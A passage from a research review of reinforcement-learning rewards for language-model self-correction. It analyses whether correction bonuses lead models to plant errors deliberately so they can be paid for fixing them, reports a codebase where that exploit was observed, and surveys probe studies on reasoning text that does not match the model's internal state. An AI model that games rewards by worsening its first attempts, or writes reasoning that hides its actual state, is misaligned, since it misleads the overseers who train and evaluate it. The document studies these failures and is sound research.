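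*S2R* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trains models without a correction bonus. The models alternate between solving a problem and verifying the solution until a verification passes. In one version, the whole trace gets a reward of 1 if the last solution is right and −1 if it is wrong, so a clean solution and a repaired one get the same reward. In the other, each solution and each verification gets its own 1 or −1, and rewards for later steps don't count towards earlier ones. A wrong first solution therefore gets −1 whatever follows. Even if a trainer added up these rewards over the trace, planting an error would gain nothing, because the −1 for the wrong solution would cancel the 1 for correctly judging it wrong.

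Before reinforcement learning, Ma and colleagues train their models to imitate transcripts in which one or more wrong solutions precede a right one. As a safeguard, they exclude the wrong solutions from the training loss, so the model learns to write the verifications and the final solution without learning to write the errors. After reinforcement learning, the average number of attempts their Llama model made on the easiest MATH problems fell from about 3.3 to 2.2, whereas planting errors would have raised it.

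*SRPO* (Wan, Dou and colleagues, 2025) uses a more complicated reward to train models to answer questions about images by writing a solution, a reflection and a second solution. The part of the reward that judges the reflection gives 0.5 for repairing a wrong answer and 0.25 for keeping a right one. Alone, this part would favor making an error and repairing it over being right from the start. But a right first solution receives a separate 0.5, so the total is 0.75 for keeping a right answer and 0.5 for repairing a wrong one.

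SRPO does reward unnecessary reflection. A model whose first answer was correct gets 0.25 for including a properly formatted reflection and another 0.25 for keeping its answer. SRPO's preparatory training also lacks S2R's safeguard, because the imitation loss covers the first answer as well as the reflection and the final answer. About 70% of the first answers in the data contained errors, so this stage trains the model to write an error before a reflection, though imitating those answers may not have changed the model much because it had generated them itself.

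The table compares how much each reward gives for the first attempt. It leaves out amounts that are the same in both cases and assumes the model always keeps a right answer.

| Reward | Right, then kept | Wrong, then repaired | Staging pays if repairs succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, as run (α = 10, γ = 0) | 1 | 0 | Never |
| The same bonus with γ = 1 | 2 | 11 | More than 18% of the time |
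| Cho and colleagues, w = 0 | 0 | 1 | At all |
| Cho and colleagues, w = 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | More than 50% of the time |
| Ma and colleagues, whole trace | 1 | 1 | Never |
| Ma and colleagues, each action | 1 | −1 | Never |
| Wan and colleagues | 0.75 | 0.5 | Never |

A reward that encourages manufactured errors is easy to create but not hard to avoid. SCoRe and SRPO both include a bonus that favours repaired errors. The discount factor in SCoRe and the reward for the first solution in SRPO keep this bonus from encouraging manufactured errors, so someone who copied only the bonus would lose that protection.

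### What the remedies cost

Setting γ to 0, as SCoRe did, completely removes the reward for making an error in order to fix it. But the model also gets no credit when its first attempt helps the second, for example by laying out its working so that mistakes are easier to find. The method also needs a boundary between attempts and a score for each. S2R gets both by making the model label its actions, which is harder to arrange in free-form reasoning, where a correction may begin in the middle of a sentence.

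Another option is to keep first attempts close to those of the original model. SCoRe's first stage does this with a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. But a penalty of ordinary size would not outweigh a badly designed bonus. If the original model makes a certain easy slip once in 1,000 attempts and the trained model makes it every time, the divergence is at least the natural logarithm of 1,000, about 6.9. At the coefficient of 0.1 that SCoRe used in its first stage for mathematics, the penalty can be as little as 0.69, while a sure repair under full credit adds 9 to the reward. The coefficient would have to be about 1.3 to deter the slip, which would also hold back ordinary improvement in first attempts.

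Cho and colleagues found another problem when they tried SCoRe's first stage on small models. The penalty grew out of control, the reward fell to zero and training collapsed. They attribute this to the models writing nearly the same program twice, so that a penalty meant for the first attempt also restrains the second. In support, they report that a model first trained to make its two attempts differ did not collapse, even with a penalty coefficient of 0.25.

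A trainer can also reward a right first answer more than a repair, as SRPO does. The model may then go back to never revising, which Wan and colleagues try to prevent partly by training it to imitate written reflections. Their results suggest that the rewards for keeping and repairing answers matter less than one might expect. The full method averaged 53.5% across five benchmarks, compared with 52.0% without those rewards and 49.8% for ordinary reinforcement learning.

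### Paying for good behaviour only when the answer is right

Some trainers protect rewards for good behaviour by making them depend on a right answer. In *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, Verma (2026) describes doing this for a small model that answers questions by searching a text collection. Before that, his reward was the sum of five terms: rewards for correctness and for basing answers on the retrieved text, and penalties for excessive searches, repeated searches and malformed commands. Between steps 500 and 1,000 of training, the model's score rose to about 0.50 as it learned to behave like a careful researcher, but its accuracy on held-out questions fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

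Verma then multiplied the four behavioural terms by a gate that depends on correctness:

reward = F + F·σ(F) × (behavioural terms)

F measures how much the answer overlaps with the reference answer, from 0 to 1, and σ(F) = 1/(1 + e^(−F)). The gate is 0 for a completely wrong answer, 0.31 when F is 0.5, and 0.73 for a perfect answer. Verma reports that this stopped the hacking, and that a version without the gate kept running but did worse. The size of the benefit is uncertain because two of his evaluations of the same model, each with 500 questions per dataset, gave averages of about 30.8% and 23.1%.

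The gate has a drawback at the start of training. If a task is so hard that almost every answer scores 0, the gate stays shut and the model gets no guidance on how to behave. Verma suggests starting with imitation, partial credit or easier problems.

Gating does not stop staged self-correction, because a staged correction ends in a right answer. If one of the behavioural terms were a recovery bonus of 0.5, the reward would be 1 for a clean solution and 1 + 0.73 × 0.5, about 1.37, for a staged one. The repair rate above which planting an error increases the expected reward would rise from 67% to 73%. To prevent staging, the gate would have to allow the bonus only for errors that the model could not have avoided, and the text alone does not show a grader which errors those are.

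### Marking a wrong step wrong even after a repair

Penalising wrong steps requires a label for each step, and the usual automated way of producing these labels favours errors that a model can fix. In Monte Carlo estimation, a model continues the solution several times from a given step, and the step gets a good label if the continuations reach the right answer. In the yes-or-no version, one success is enough. Suppose a model repairs a certain error in only 20% of continuations. With eight independent continuations, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%. The easier an error is to repair, the more likely it is to be labelled correct, so a reward based on these labels would be least likely to penalise the easily repaired errors that staged self-correction relies on.

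Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*, adjust step labels to account for later repairs. Another language model, the judge, reads each successful continuation and checks whether a later step explicitly revises the step being labelled. If so, that continuation no longer counts as evidence that the step was right. The researchers compared the labels with human judgements of the same steps, using each of seven models to write the continuations. When Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct wrote them, agreement with the human judgements rose from 61% to 68% with a small judge model and to 71% with a larger one. The F1 score, which combines the share of good steps labelled "good" with the share of "good" labels that are right, rose from 0.52 to 0.69 and 0.71 respectively.

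The correction requires a judge to read every successful continuation, and nearly three labels in ten still differed from the human ones. A judge that looks for explicit revisions may also miss a model that replaces a wrong number without flagging the change. Penalising every wrong step may discourage useful trial and error. In S2R, for two of the three models, rewarding each action produced a slightly lower average than rewarding the final answer, and for the third the averages were about the same. Ma and colleagues suggest that judging only the outcome lets a capable model explore more freely.

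### Rewarding admissions separately

Developers who want models to be open about their mistakes can reward the admission without letting it affect the reward for the task. *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (OpenAI, December 2025) tests this approach. After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and training rewards that account only for honesty. When the model had misbehaved in its answer, it often confessed, and training made the confessions modestly more honest.

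The separation protects against planted errors only if an honest report that nothing went wrong receives the same reward as an honest admission. If admissions received more, the model would again benefit from having something to admit, provided that training also credited the confession's reward to the answer. Confessions are also limited to what the model can report. A model that became careless under a correction bonus may have no record that it used to avoid such errors, so it could honestly describe each one as an accident.

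## Have models been seen making errors in order to correct them?

The most direct report is one sentence in an appendix by Abbasloo and Cheng, two researchers at Microsoft, who write that the exploit of making the first answer worse in order to have something to correct "is real and has been observed in this codebase". They give no rate, transcript or learning curve, and they don't identify the reward that produced it. In the other report, Cho and colleagues rewarded only improvement and saw first-attempt scores fall, but this doesn't show whether their models could still have written the better programs.

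### A reward under which staging can only tie

Abbasloo and Cheng were trying to fix a different problem. Language models often give up a right answer when someone argues against it. In their method, Self-Disagreement, a model answers a question and then, in a separate context, argues against its answer without being told whether that answer is right. It then returns to its original role, judges whether the counter-argument's answer is correct, and gives a final answer. A program checks the first answer, the judgment and the final answer against a reference. The counter-argument is not rewarded, so the model has no incentive to make it weak.

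The model earns 1 for a right first answer, 0.4 for a right ruling and 1 for a right final answer. A right final answer earns 2 instead if the first answer and the counter-argument were both wrong. The model loses 0.5 if it abandons a right answer, or if it stays wrong after a counter-argument that was right. Training credits the total to the first answer as well as the final one, so the reward for correcting a manufactured error could in principle reinforce making it. The table gives the totals, assuming that the ruling is right exactly when the final answer is right.

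| First answer | Counter-argument | Final answer | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right or wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Right | 2.4 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | 1.4 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | 0.5 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | −0.5 |

A repaired error can therefore earn at most as much as a right answer that the model keeps, and only if the counter-argument is also wrong. If the model planted an error that it could easily fix, it would probably point out the right answer when arguing against itself, and the repair would earn only 1.4. When both the first answer and the counter-argument were wrong, the trained models found the right answer only about 4% of the time.

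The comparison changes if the model often gives up right answers. In tests against 17 challengers, the untrained Gemma-2 9B, one of the study's two main models, kept a right answer against a wrong counter-argument 25% of the time and accepted a right counter-argument 93% of the time. At those rates, a right answer followed by a wrong counter-argument earns about 0.98 on average, while a wrong answer followed by a right counter-argument earns about 1.27. A model that gives in to almost any counter-argument can therefore sometimes gain by being wrong first. Over all the exchanges in the test, however, a right first answer still earned about 1.5 and a wrong one less than 1. Training widened this gap by teaching the model to keep right answers.

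The exploit may have come from an earlier version of the reward. One variant that Abbasloo and Cheng tested favours staging. It gives only 0.5 for a right first answer and adds 0.3 when the model corrects itself, so a right answer that the model keeps scores 1.9, while an error it corrects when faced with a wrong counter-argument scores 2.7. Yet first-answer accuracy was 70.6% under this variant and 71.0% under the main reward, a difference of one question out of 327, with one training run for each reward.

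This result doesn't show that models resist such a reward. To gain from staging errors, the model would have needed to repair them at least about two thirds of the time, but it almost never repaired natural errors in the same situation. It also had little reason to plant errors, because natural ones were plentiful. Of 2,629 questions, Abbasloo and Cheng kept for training only the 476 that the untrained model got right between 5% and 60% of the time.

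### Did first answers get worse?

Abbasloo and Cheng had seen the exploit, so they checked for it. First-answer accuracy did not fall in the models they trained with counter-arguments. They also measured how often the final answer repeated the counter-argument's answer, because a model that copies can appear to correct itself. This happened 69% of the time when training rewarded only the first answer, and between 39% and 42% of the time when it also rewarded the ruling. Finally, they checked whether models gained reward through malformed answers. In all but one case, less than 2% of answers were unreadable.

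First-answer accuracy rose in every version of the training, so the researchers treat it as a control and base no claim on it. A model that refused every counter-argument would also pass all three checks. Rising average accuracy can also hide some planted errors. If practice added five points and planted errors took away two, accuracy would still rise by three.

Comparing models with different training avoids part of this problem. The next table gives first-answer accuracy averaged over nine benchmarks, with the standard deviation across three training runs (or, for the untrained models, across eight sampled answers). "Revision" means a second pass with no counter-argument, and "self-verification" means the model also had to judge its own first answer.

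| Training | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% ± 0.5 | 27.0% ± 1.3 |
| Single answer | 54.1% ± 0.1 | 37.0% ± 0.4 |
| Revision | 54.2% ± 0.4 | 36.9% ± 0.4 |
| Self-verification | 54.9% ± 0.4 | 37.1% ± 0.3 |
| Self-Disagreement | 55.6% ± 0.4 | 36.9% ± 0.5 |
| SCoRe | 55.3% ± 0.3 | 32.9% ± 3.7 |

Self-Disagreement did no worse on first answers than training on single answers, where the model had nothing to gain from an error. SCoRe on Gemma was the odd result, scoring about four points below the other trained models. SCoRe is also the only method in the table with an explicit bonus for improving on the first attempt. Abbasloo and Cheng set this bonus to α = 10, as in the original.

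Whether this shows that Gemma learned to plant errors depends partly on how Abbasloo and Cheng assigned credit. Kumar and colleagues gave each attempt credit only for its own reward. Abbasloo and Cheng write that their rewards are "per turn, with no discounting across turns". This could mean that they did the same, or that the first attempt received full credit for the second one's reward, in which case training would have rewarded planting errors.

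There are also several innocent explanations for the four-point gap. In training, between 4.8% and 5.4% of SCoRe's first attempts on Gemma were malformed, and unusable answers score zero on the benchmarks. If the trained model produced malformed answers equally often in testing, and no more often on easy questions than on hard ones, this would explain about two of the four points. For the first half of training, SCoRe also keeps first attempts close to those of the untrained model, which scored 10 points below the other trained models. Finally, the three runs varied so much that the gap is only about two standard errors, which chance could easily produce with so few runs.

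The pattern across benchmarks isn't what we would expect if the model were planting errors, either. The shortfall was largest on an SAT mathematics test, where SCoRe averaged 66.7% and the other trained models at least 82%. But on Omni-MATH, a set of olympiad problems, SCoRe had the best first answers, at 17.1% against 16.2% for the next best. Training Qwen with the same recipe produced no shortfall. Abbasloo and Cheng don't report how often Gemma repaired its errors under SCoRe's own prompt, so readers can't check whether repairs rose as first attempts got worse.

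### Other rewards for improvement

Some newer training methods include a reward that could encourage staging. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MM-ReCoder*, train a model to write code that reproduces a chart from an image. The model sees the chart its code draws, or an error message if the code fails, and then revises the code. The reward for the two versions together is

R₂ + γR₁ + η·B

where R₁ and R₂ score the first and second versions, and B is 1 if the second scores higher than the first and 0 otherwise. In this formula γ is the weight of the first version, not a discount factor, and η is the size of the optional bonus.

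Because B is all or nothing, the smallest improvement earns the full bonus. A model could leave a label off the first chart, add it to the second and collect η, while losing only γ times the value of the label. Tang and colleagues report that the model performed best with γ at 0, where a worse first chart carries no penalty. Any bonus added at that setting would reward making errors in order to fix them, provided that training credited the bonus to both versions.

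Their method also has a stage that avoids the problem. The model writes one first version for each chart, then eight revisions of it. Training compares the revisions with one another and updates the model only on their text. Because all eight start from the same first version, a bad first version is not reinforced when they succeed. Tang and colleagues observed that first versions improved during this stage even though training never directly rewarded them.

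Allowing retries alone doesn't seem to make a model worse. *Learning from Failures in Multi-Attempt Reinforcement Learning* (2025) extends the question-answering task from DeepSeek-R1 to allow several attempts. Training on this extended task modestly raised a model's baseline performance on mathematics benchmarks and greatly improved its ability to correct mistakes after feedback.

A brief search found no further reports from 2025 or 2026 of a model making its first attempt worse so that it could earn a reward for improving it. This is weak evidence that the behavior is rare, because a developer who notices first attempts getting worse will probably change the reward rather than publish the failure.

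### Learning errors from examples

Models might also learn the habit without any reward. A language model learns to produce text like its training data, so training it on errors followed by corrections could teach it to make the errors.

Wu and colleagues wanted to teach self-correction without the expense of reinforcement learning. They trained three models of about one billion parameters on worked solutions to four-digit multiplications and four-by-four Sudoku puzzles. They trained one copy of each model only on error-free solutions. For the other copy, a fifth of the solutions had one to four wrong steps, each followed by "Ah! I made a mistake" and the right step. Like Ma and colleagues, they excluded the wrong steps from the training loss.

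The inserted errors helped only a little. Accuracy rose by less than 5 points on multiplication. On Sudoku, it rose by about 10 points for two of the models and not at all for the third. The researchers graded only final answers, so an error that a model made and then corrected would not show up in these figures.

The researchers also tested repairs directly, by cutting off a solution just after an error and letting the model continue. On multiplication, the Qwen model trained on inserted errors corrected 99% of new errors from the same source, but only 40% of the natural errors made by a copy trained on clean solutions. On Sudoku, it recognised 94% of inserted errors but only 8% of the copy's natural ones. The natural errors themselves were familiar. When the researchers generated 10,000 artificial errors for each of 100 natural errors in multiplication, they reproduced at least 95% of the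 natural ones exactly. The models also often noticed a mistake without fixing it, announcing the error and then writing the same wrong step again.

These models had no incentive to make errors on purpose. They corrected inserted errors more often than their own, which is the opposite of what we would expect if they were planting easy errors to fix, although they had practised on inserted errors.

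The researchers also prompted language models to write realistic errors, but the models often admitted that they were making a mistake or made implausible errors. Nobody had trained these models to make convincing errors, so this shows only that the skill doesn't come automatically.

### Does training on errors make a model err more?

Ye, Xu and colleagues tested this in *Physics of Language Models* (2024) by including the errors in the training loss. They trained language models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems, in which each step of a solution calculates one quantity from others. Before each step, a program had a fixed probability of inserting an error, which was the name of a quantity that could not be calculated yet, followed by a marker meaning "go back". The program could insert several errors in a row, so a probability of 50% produced an average of one error per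 step, and 20% produced an average of one every four steps.

The models made far fewer errors than their training data contained. At an error rate of 20%, a 15-step solution in the data has nearly four errors on average, but the models went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem, even on long problems. At 50%, such a solution has about 15 errors, and the models went back two to four times. Excluding the errors from the loss made the models go back less often but had little effect on accuracy. On the hardest problems in one test set, accuracy rose from 78% for models trained on clean solutions to 94% for models trained at the 50% error rate.

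Ye and colleagues explain that even at an error rate of 20%, the next step in the data is correct 80% of the time. The errors are also spread over many quantities, so any particular error is unlikely. A model that tends to choose likely continuations will therefore rarely make an error.

Reinforcement learning could remove both protections. It usually samples from the model's full distribution to explore, and a model that matched its training data exactly would then make errors as often as they appear in the data. A bonus for corrections would also most strongly reinforce whichever error the model corrected most reliably, which could make that error a likely continuation. So these results are reassuring about imitation, but they don't show what happens once training rewards particular errors.

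Ye and colleagues also tried training data with fake mistakes, which are easier to produce. They made each one by taking a step from later in the solution and inserting it early, where it might already have been valid. In effect, some of the examples taught models to retract correct steps. Models trained on this data went back more often than those trained on real errors. When fake mistakes were inserted at a rate of 10%, average accuracy was 95.5%, compared with 91.8% for training on clean solutions. At a rate of 50%, it fell to 74.6%.

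### An experiment that would settle it

To find out whether a correction bonus causes manufactured errors, researchers could train the same model on the same questions with and without the bonus, several times each. SCoRe is a good place to start because researchers can set its bonus, α, and discount factor, γ, separately. They could train four versions, with the bonus on or off and credit either shared between attempts or kept separate. If the incentive matters, first attempts should get worse only when the bonus is on and credit is shared. If they also got worse with the bonus on and credit separate, the likely cause would be a side effect of training the second attempt.

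The questions should include many that the model almost always gets right before training, since new errors on those are clearly avoidable. A model that rarely makes errors may never learn that making and correcting them increases its reward, so the researchers could start some runs from a model that has already imitated a few examples of errors and corrections. If the errors disappeared in those runs even though making and correcting them increased reward, lack of exploration could not be the reason.

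The researchers should then measure first-attempt accuracy with and without a chance to revise. In both training and testing, the prompt would have to tell the model whether it will get a second attempt, because it can't know otherwise. A model that makes more errors only when it can revise is planting them selectively, while one that makes more in both cases has become careless. Either would count as staged self-correction.

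Researchers could train a probe on clean solutions and apply it just before the model writes something wrong, to test whether the right answer was available inside the model at that point. They would need to run the same test on errors from the same model trained without the bonus, for comparison, because a probe can detect signs of a mistake even when nothing is staged. Ye and colleagues trained models only on correct solutions, and a probe applied right after a model named a quantity it could not yet calculate detected the problem about 60% of the time.

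The timing of the probe also matters, because a model that was holding back the right answer should have a correct internal state before the slip. Ye and colleagues suggest that the model may represent the quantity as ready until it has written the name, and detect the problem only when it starts the calculation. An earlier paper in the series, Part 2.1 of *Physics of Language Models* (2024), found that probes could reveal some mistakes before the model had written the first step, because its internal state was already wrong.

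The table shows how the results would differ. Each entry compares the version with the bonus and shared credit to the same training without the bonus.

| | Errors when a second attempt is coming | Errors when there is only one attempt | Right answer readable before the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective planting | More | About the same | More often |
| Carelessness | More | More | No more often |
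| No manufactured errors | About the same | About the same | No more often |

The experiment would need about 1,500 independent questions per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in first-attempt accuracy from 60% to 55%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall from 60% to 58% would take about 9,400 per version. Testing every version on the same questions would reduce these numbers, while differences between training runs would increase them. By the same calculation, Abbasloo and Cheng, who compared their reward variants on 327 questions, could reliably detect only falls of about 10 points or more.

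## When current models backtrack, has anything changed inside them?

The experiment above needs a model trained with a correction bonus. Several research groups have studied an easier question, whether an ordinary reasoning model's answer has changed when it writes "wait, that is wrong". Usually it hasn't, because most written reflection ends with the answer it started from. But models backtrack more often when their activations indicate doubt, so backtracking partly reflects their internal state.

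### How often does reflection change an answer?

Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, collected 3,427 solutions from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems. A language model marked every line of visible reasoning that offered a possible final answer, and a program checked whether each answer was right. The researchers counted the text between one answer and the next as a reflection.

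More than 90% of reflections left the answer unchanged, and usually fewer than 2% corrected a wrong answer. The text after a model's first answer took up 17% to 48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points, depending on the model.

When the first answer is right, this re-checking is idle reflection, not staged self-correction. Only the roughly 2% of reflections that repaired something could include staged corrections of a final answer, so such corrections can't be common in these models. The count starts at the first complete answer, so it misses errors that a model makes and fixes before then.

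The 2% figure also makes the models look worse at repair than they are, since a right answer leaves nothing to repair. A fairer measure is how often a right answer directly follows a wrong one. In small models that Kang and colleagues fine-tuned, this happened between 3.6% and 5.9% of the time. Varying the share of training examples that contained a real repair, from none to all, made no consistent difference. Overall accuracy didn't fall either, though it might have if the models had learned the errors along with the repairs.

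d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models*, looked for a change of strategy partway through a solution. They trained Qwen and Llama models of up to 8 billion parameters on mathematics, and the smallest also on cryptic crosswords and sliding-block puzzles. GPT-4o then labelled more than a million traces and found a change of strategy in 6.3% of them. For the smallest model, traces with a change were right 2.6% of the time, compared with 16.4% for the rest.

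That gap comes mostly from pooling the three tasks. By the paper's figures, more than four fifths of the changes came from the sliding-block puzzles, which the model almost never solved anyway. On mathematics alone, traces with a change were right 14% of the time, compared with 33% for traces without one. The gap shrinks to about 8 points when comparing traces of the same problem. Even the smaller gap doesn't show that changing strategy did harm, because a model may change strategy when its first one is failing.

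Changes of strategy also did not become more frequent during training. If training had rewarded staged corrections of this kind, the rate should have gone up. The paper also covers DeepSeek-R1 but gives two incompatible rates for it, at most 0.25% in one place and about 5% in another.

### Reading an answer before the model writes it

Counting answers in the text cannot show whether the text reports what is happening inside the model. Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, compared the two in DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion parameters, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS, which has 120 billion. The models answered multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Redux, which mainly tests recall across 57 subjects, and GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions. At many points in each response, the researchers tried to predict the model's final choice in three ways:

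- A probe read the model's activations up to that point.
- A forced answer cut the reasoning short and made the model choose at once.
- A monitor, in this case Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the text so far and named the option it favoured, or replied that it couldn't tell.

If the probe and the forced answer identify the choice well before the monitor can, the model has settled on an answer that its text does not yet reveal. This was common on MMLU. When asked what "New World Order" meant, R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times. Before R1 wrote anything, the probe had already assigned more than 90% probability to the answer R1 eventually gave.

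On GPQA-Diamond, the accuracy of a monitor reading R1's text rose almost as fast as that of a probe reading its activations. The difference between the two rates, probe minus monitor, was 0.012, compared with 0.417 on MMLU. For GPT-OSS it was 0.227 on GPQA-Diamond and 0.435 on MMLU, so harder questions narrowed the gap but did not close it. Smaller models distilled from R1 (trained to imitate its outputs) also showed a smaller gap on MMLU early in their reasoning, probably because the questions were harder for them.

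A probe can therefore save tokens by stopping the model once its answer is settled. Boppana and colleagues report savings of up to 80% on MMLU and 30% on GPQA-Diamond with similar accuracy. With the probe's threshold at 95% confidence, R1 used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its accuracy. Most of the text it skipped, including any backtracking, would have made little difference to its accuracy.

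### Do models backtrack when they are already sure?

The monitor also labelled turning points in the reasoning: backtracks, which explicitly correct an earlier step; realisations, which bring a new insight that changes direction; and reconsiderations, which question what came before. The researchers then set apart the MMLU responses in which the probe's confidence in an answer stayed at 90% or higher throughout. These steady responses made up 215 of R1's 522 and 124 of GPT-OSS's 514.

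| Turning points per 1,000 steps | R1, steady | R1, other | GPT-OSS, steady | GPT-OSS, other |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsiderations | 15 | 33 | 43 | 68 |
| Realisations | 4 | 9 | 2 | 12 |
| Backtracks | 1 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| All (rounded separately) | 20 | 45 | 53 | 96 |

Both models wrote roughly half as many turning points per step when the probe's confidence stayed high throughout. This is the best evidence that backtracking isn't only for show, because if it were, models should write "wait" about as often when their answer is settled as when it is in doubt.

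The evidence is weaker than Boppana and colleagues suggest in their abstract, where they write that turning points occur "almost exclusively" in responses in which the probe shows large shifts of belief. Their overall rates, 38 turning points per 1,000 steps for R1 and 89 for GPT-OSS, imply that about one in seven of R1's turning points and one in ten of GPT-OSS's came in steady responses. The other responses did not all contain a shift, either, since that group would include a response in which the probe stayed at 85% throughout. The table therefore links backtracking to doubt, which is not quite the same as a change of answer.

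To test for a change more directly, the researchers checked whether turning points came near jumps of at least 20 points in the probe's top probability. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the ten steps after a jump as elsewhere. On GPQA-Diamond, that link disappeared. For GPT-OSS, the turning point sometimes seemed to appear in the text before the probe's output shifted. The results also depended heavily on the jump size and number of steps chosen, and the researchers concluded that the timing followed no consistent pattern.

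Some individual cases still look like genuine corrections. When asked what a line of code would print in Python 3, R1 first reasoned as if the code were in Python 2, and the probe's confidence in the Python 2 answer rose to 90%. At step 38, R1 noted the difference between the versions, and its text and the probe's prediction both switched to another answer.

### Steps that change nothing

Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, tested nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters on seven benchmarks. After each reasoning step they applied the logit lens, which treats the activations at one layer as if they came from the last layer and reads off the next-token probabilities. If the token for the correct answer had a probability above 0.3, they counted the model as committed to it. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text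 yet. On average, the two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps.

The researchers sorted the mismatches into five overlapping types. The largest, at 58.0% of detections, was what they call confabulated steps, in which the text continues but the probability of the correct answer changes by less than 0.02. That threshold makes it less striking that, in 314 responses with such steps, the model's committed answer never changed during them.

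Their interventions are better evidence. Replacing the text of these steps with other text changed final accuracy by only 0.2 points. Cutting the reasoning off at one of them gave 7.8 points higher accuracy than cutting it off at a random step. Much of this text does seem to contribute nothing to the answer.

But the method is poorly suited to detecting corrections because it follows only the correct answer. If a model drops one wrong answer for another, both measures can stay the same. Once the correct answer has appeared in the text, the method counts it as reached, even if the model then abandons it. If a model is wrong both internally and in its text, the method counts the two as agreeing. The 58.0% figure therefore shows that models often keep writing after they have settled on an answer, as R1 did on MMLU, but it doesn't contradict the finding that models backtrack more when in doubt.

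One of the smaller types, at 5.2% of detections, consists of corrections that the text doesn't mention. The internal signal and the text disagree for several steps and then agree again, with no "wait" or other sign of revision. In one logic problem, a Qwen model's signal disagreed with its text from step 4 to step 6 and matched it again at step 7. If these are real corrections, models also change their answers without saying so in the text.

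### Does the text of a correction do any work?

A model can write a good check and then not use it. In *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) altered the numbers in a step of reasoning and measured how much the probability the model gave its original answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps altered too. They called a step decorative if the average effect across the two tests was 0.005 or less. On the MATH problems, about 35% of Kimi-K2.6's steps and nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's were decorative.

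Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, but some were self-checks. In one example, the researchers corrupted the working before a correct check. The check contained the information needed for the right answer, but the model didn't use it and gave a wrong one. The researchers then shifted the activations at such checks in a direction typical of steps that the model does use. At best, this recovered the right answer in about 51% of cases.

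A low score doesn't always mean that a step was empty, because a step also has little effect if the model detects that an altered number is wrong and ignores it. Zhao and colleagues describe their measure as an approximate probe, not a definitive test.

Inserting an expression of doubt can greatly change a model's accuracy. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro let their smallest model answer and then queried it again with a line beginning "Wait, we need to reconsider." Its accuracy on mathematics rose from 32.2% to 40.6%. Of 320,000 pairs of answers, 50,574 went from wrong to right and 23,500 from right to wrong. In a smaller test with 40 questions per benchmark, Li and colleagues added "Wait, let me verify each step..." after the model's initial reasoning. A Qwen model's accuracy rose from 10% to 62.5% on GPQA-Diamond, while a Llama model's fell from 87.5% to 65% on a set of logic problems.

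So the words can cause a real revision, for better or worse, when someone else inserts them. When a model writes them unprompted, they may also cause a revision, or they may follow a change that has already happened. The timing in R1 and GPT-OSS is too inconsistent to rule out either possibility.

### Why the results differ

The studies measure different things, so one trace could count as a real correction by some measures and as empty by others. In the remainder problem from the start, a model writes that the remainder is 1, then "Wait", then 3. Kang and colleagues would record a reflection that corrected an answer. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro might record nothing, because the model uses the same method both times. Boppana and colleagues would record a backtrack and check whether the probe had predicted one answer with high confidence throughout the response. Li and colleagues would check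 whether the probability of "3" had passed 0.3 before "3" appeared in the text. Zhao and colleagues would alter the numbers in the correction to see whether the final answer depended on them.

A study that uses mostly easy questions will also find more empty reflection than one that uses hard ones. A large model can often pick the right option on a recall question before it writes anything, which leaves little for its reasoning to change. Even in mathematics, Kang and colleagues found more reflection on the easier problems, where there is least to fix. The models studied ranged from 1.5 billion parameters to about a trillion, and a small model that rarely solves a problem will rarely correct itself successfully.

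### What a probe can show about staging

Probe results depend on the quality of the probe. On MMLU, Boppana and colleagues could predict R1's final answer from its activations 88% of the time, averaged over the whole response. A simpler probe that looked at one token at a time was right only 32% of the time, when guessing would be right 25% of the time. On GPQA-Diamond, their better probe scored 68% for R1 and 51% for GPT-OSS. A low-confidence prediction on a hard question may therefore reflect a weak probe rather than a model that hasn't settled on an answer. But forced answers, which need no probe, also improved only gradually on hard questions, which makes the finding of genuine reasoning there more credible.

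A confident probe shows that the activations contain information about the answer, but not that the model uses it. To test whether it does, Li and colleagues removed the direction for the answer from the activations. In the most affected case, this changed whether the final answer was right on 11 of 20 questions. They tried four strengths of removal and reported whichever had the largest effect on the answer's probability. At high strengths, some outputs collapsed into repeated fragments of words, so some of the changes may have come from breaking the model.

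R1's steady responses would be a good place to look for deliberate errors, and they contained about one backtrack per 1,000 steps. Boppana and colleagues don't report whether an error preceded each of these backtracks. Where none did, the model was retracting something correct, which isn't staged self-correction.

Finding the right answer in the activations while the text goes wrong would not be enough to show that a model erred on purpose, because ordinary models produce that mismatch too. Li and colleagues describe a physics question on which Llama 3.1 8B gave the correct option a probability of at least 0.89 through 15 steps, while its written calculation produced the wrong value for the speed. Nothing suggests that anyone had rewarded the model for this.

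A real shift of belief also doesn't show that the error was unavoidable. If a bonus for corrections had made a model careless, its backtracking would look just like R1's in the Python example. The probe results are evidence against backtracking as pure performance, but they can't rule out this kind of staging.

### How the tested models were trained

None of these studies tested a correction bonus. d'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro trained their models with the same group-comparison algorithm as R1-Zero, and they leave it to future work to reward models for revising earlier answers. Their prompts also invited the models to reconsider, so even the changes of strategy they call spontaneous were somewhat encouraged.

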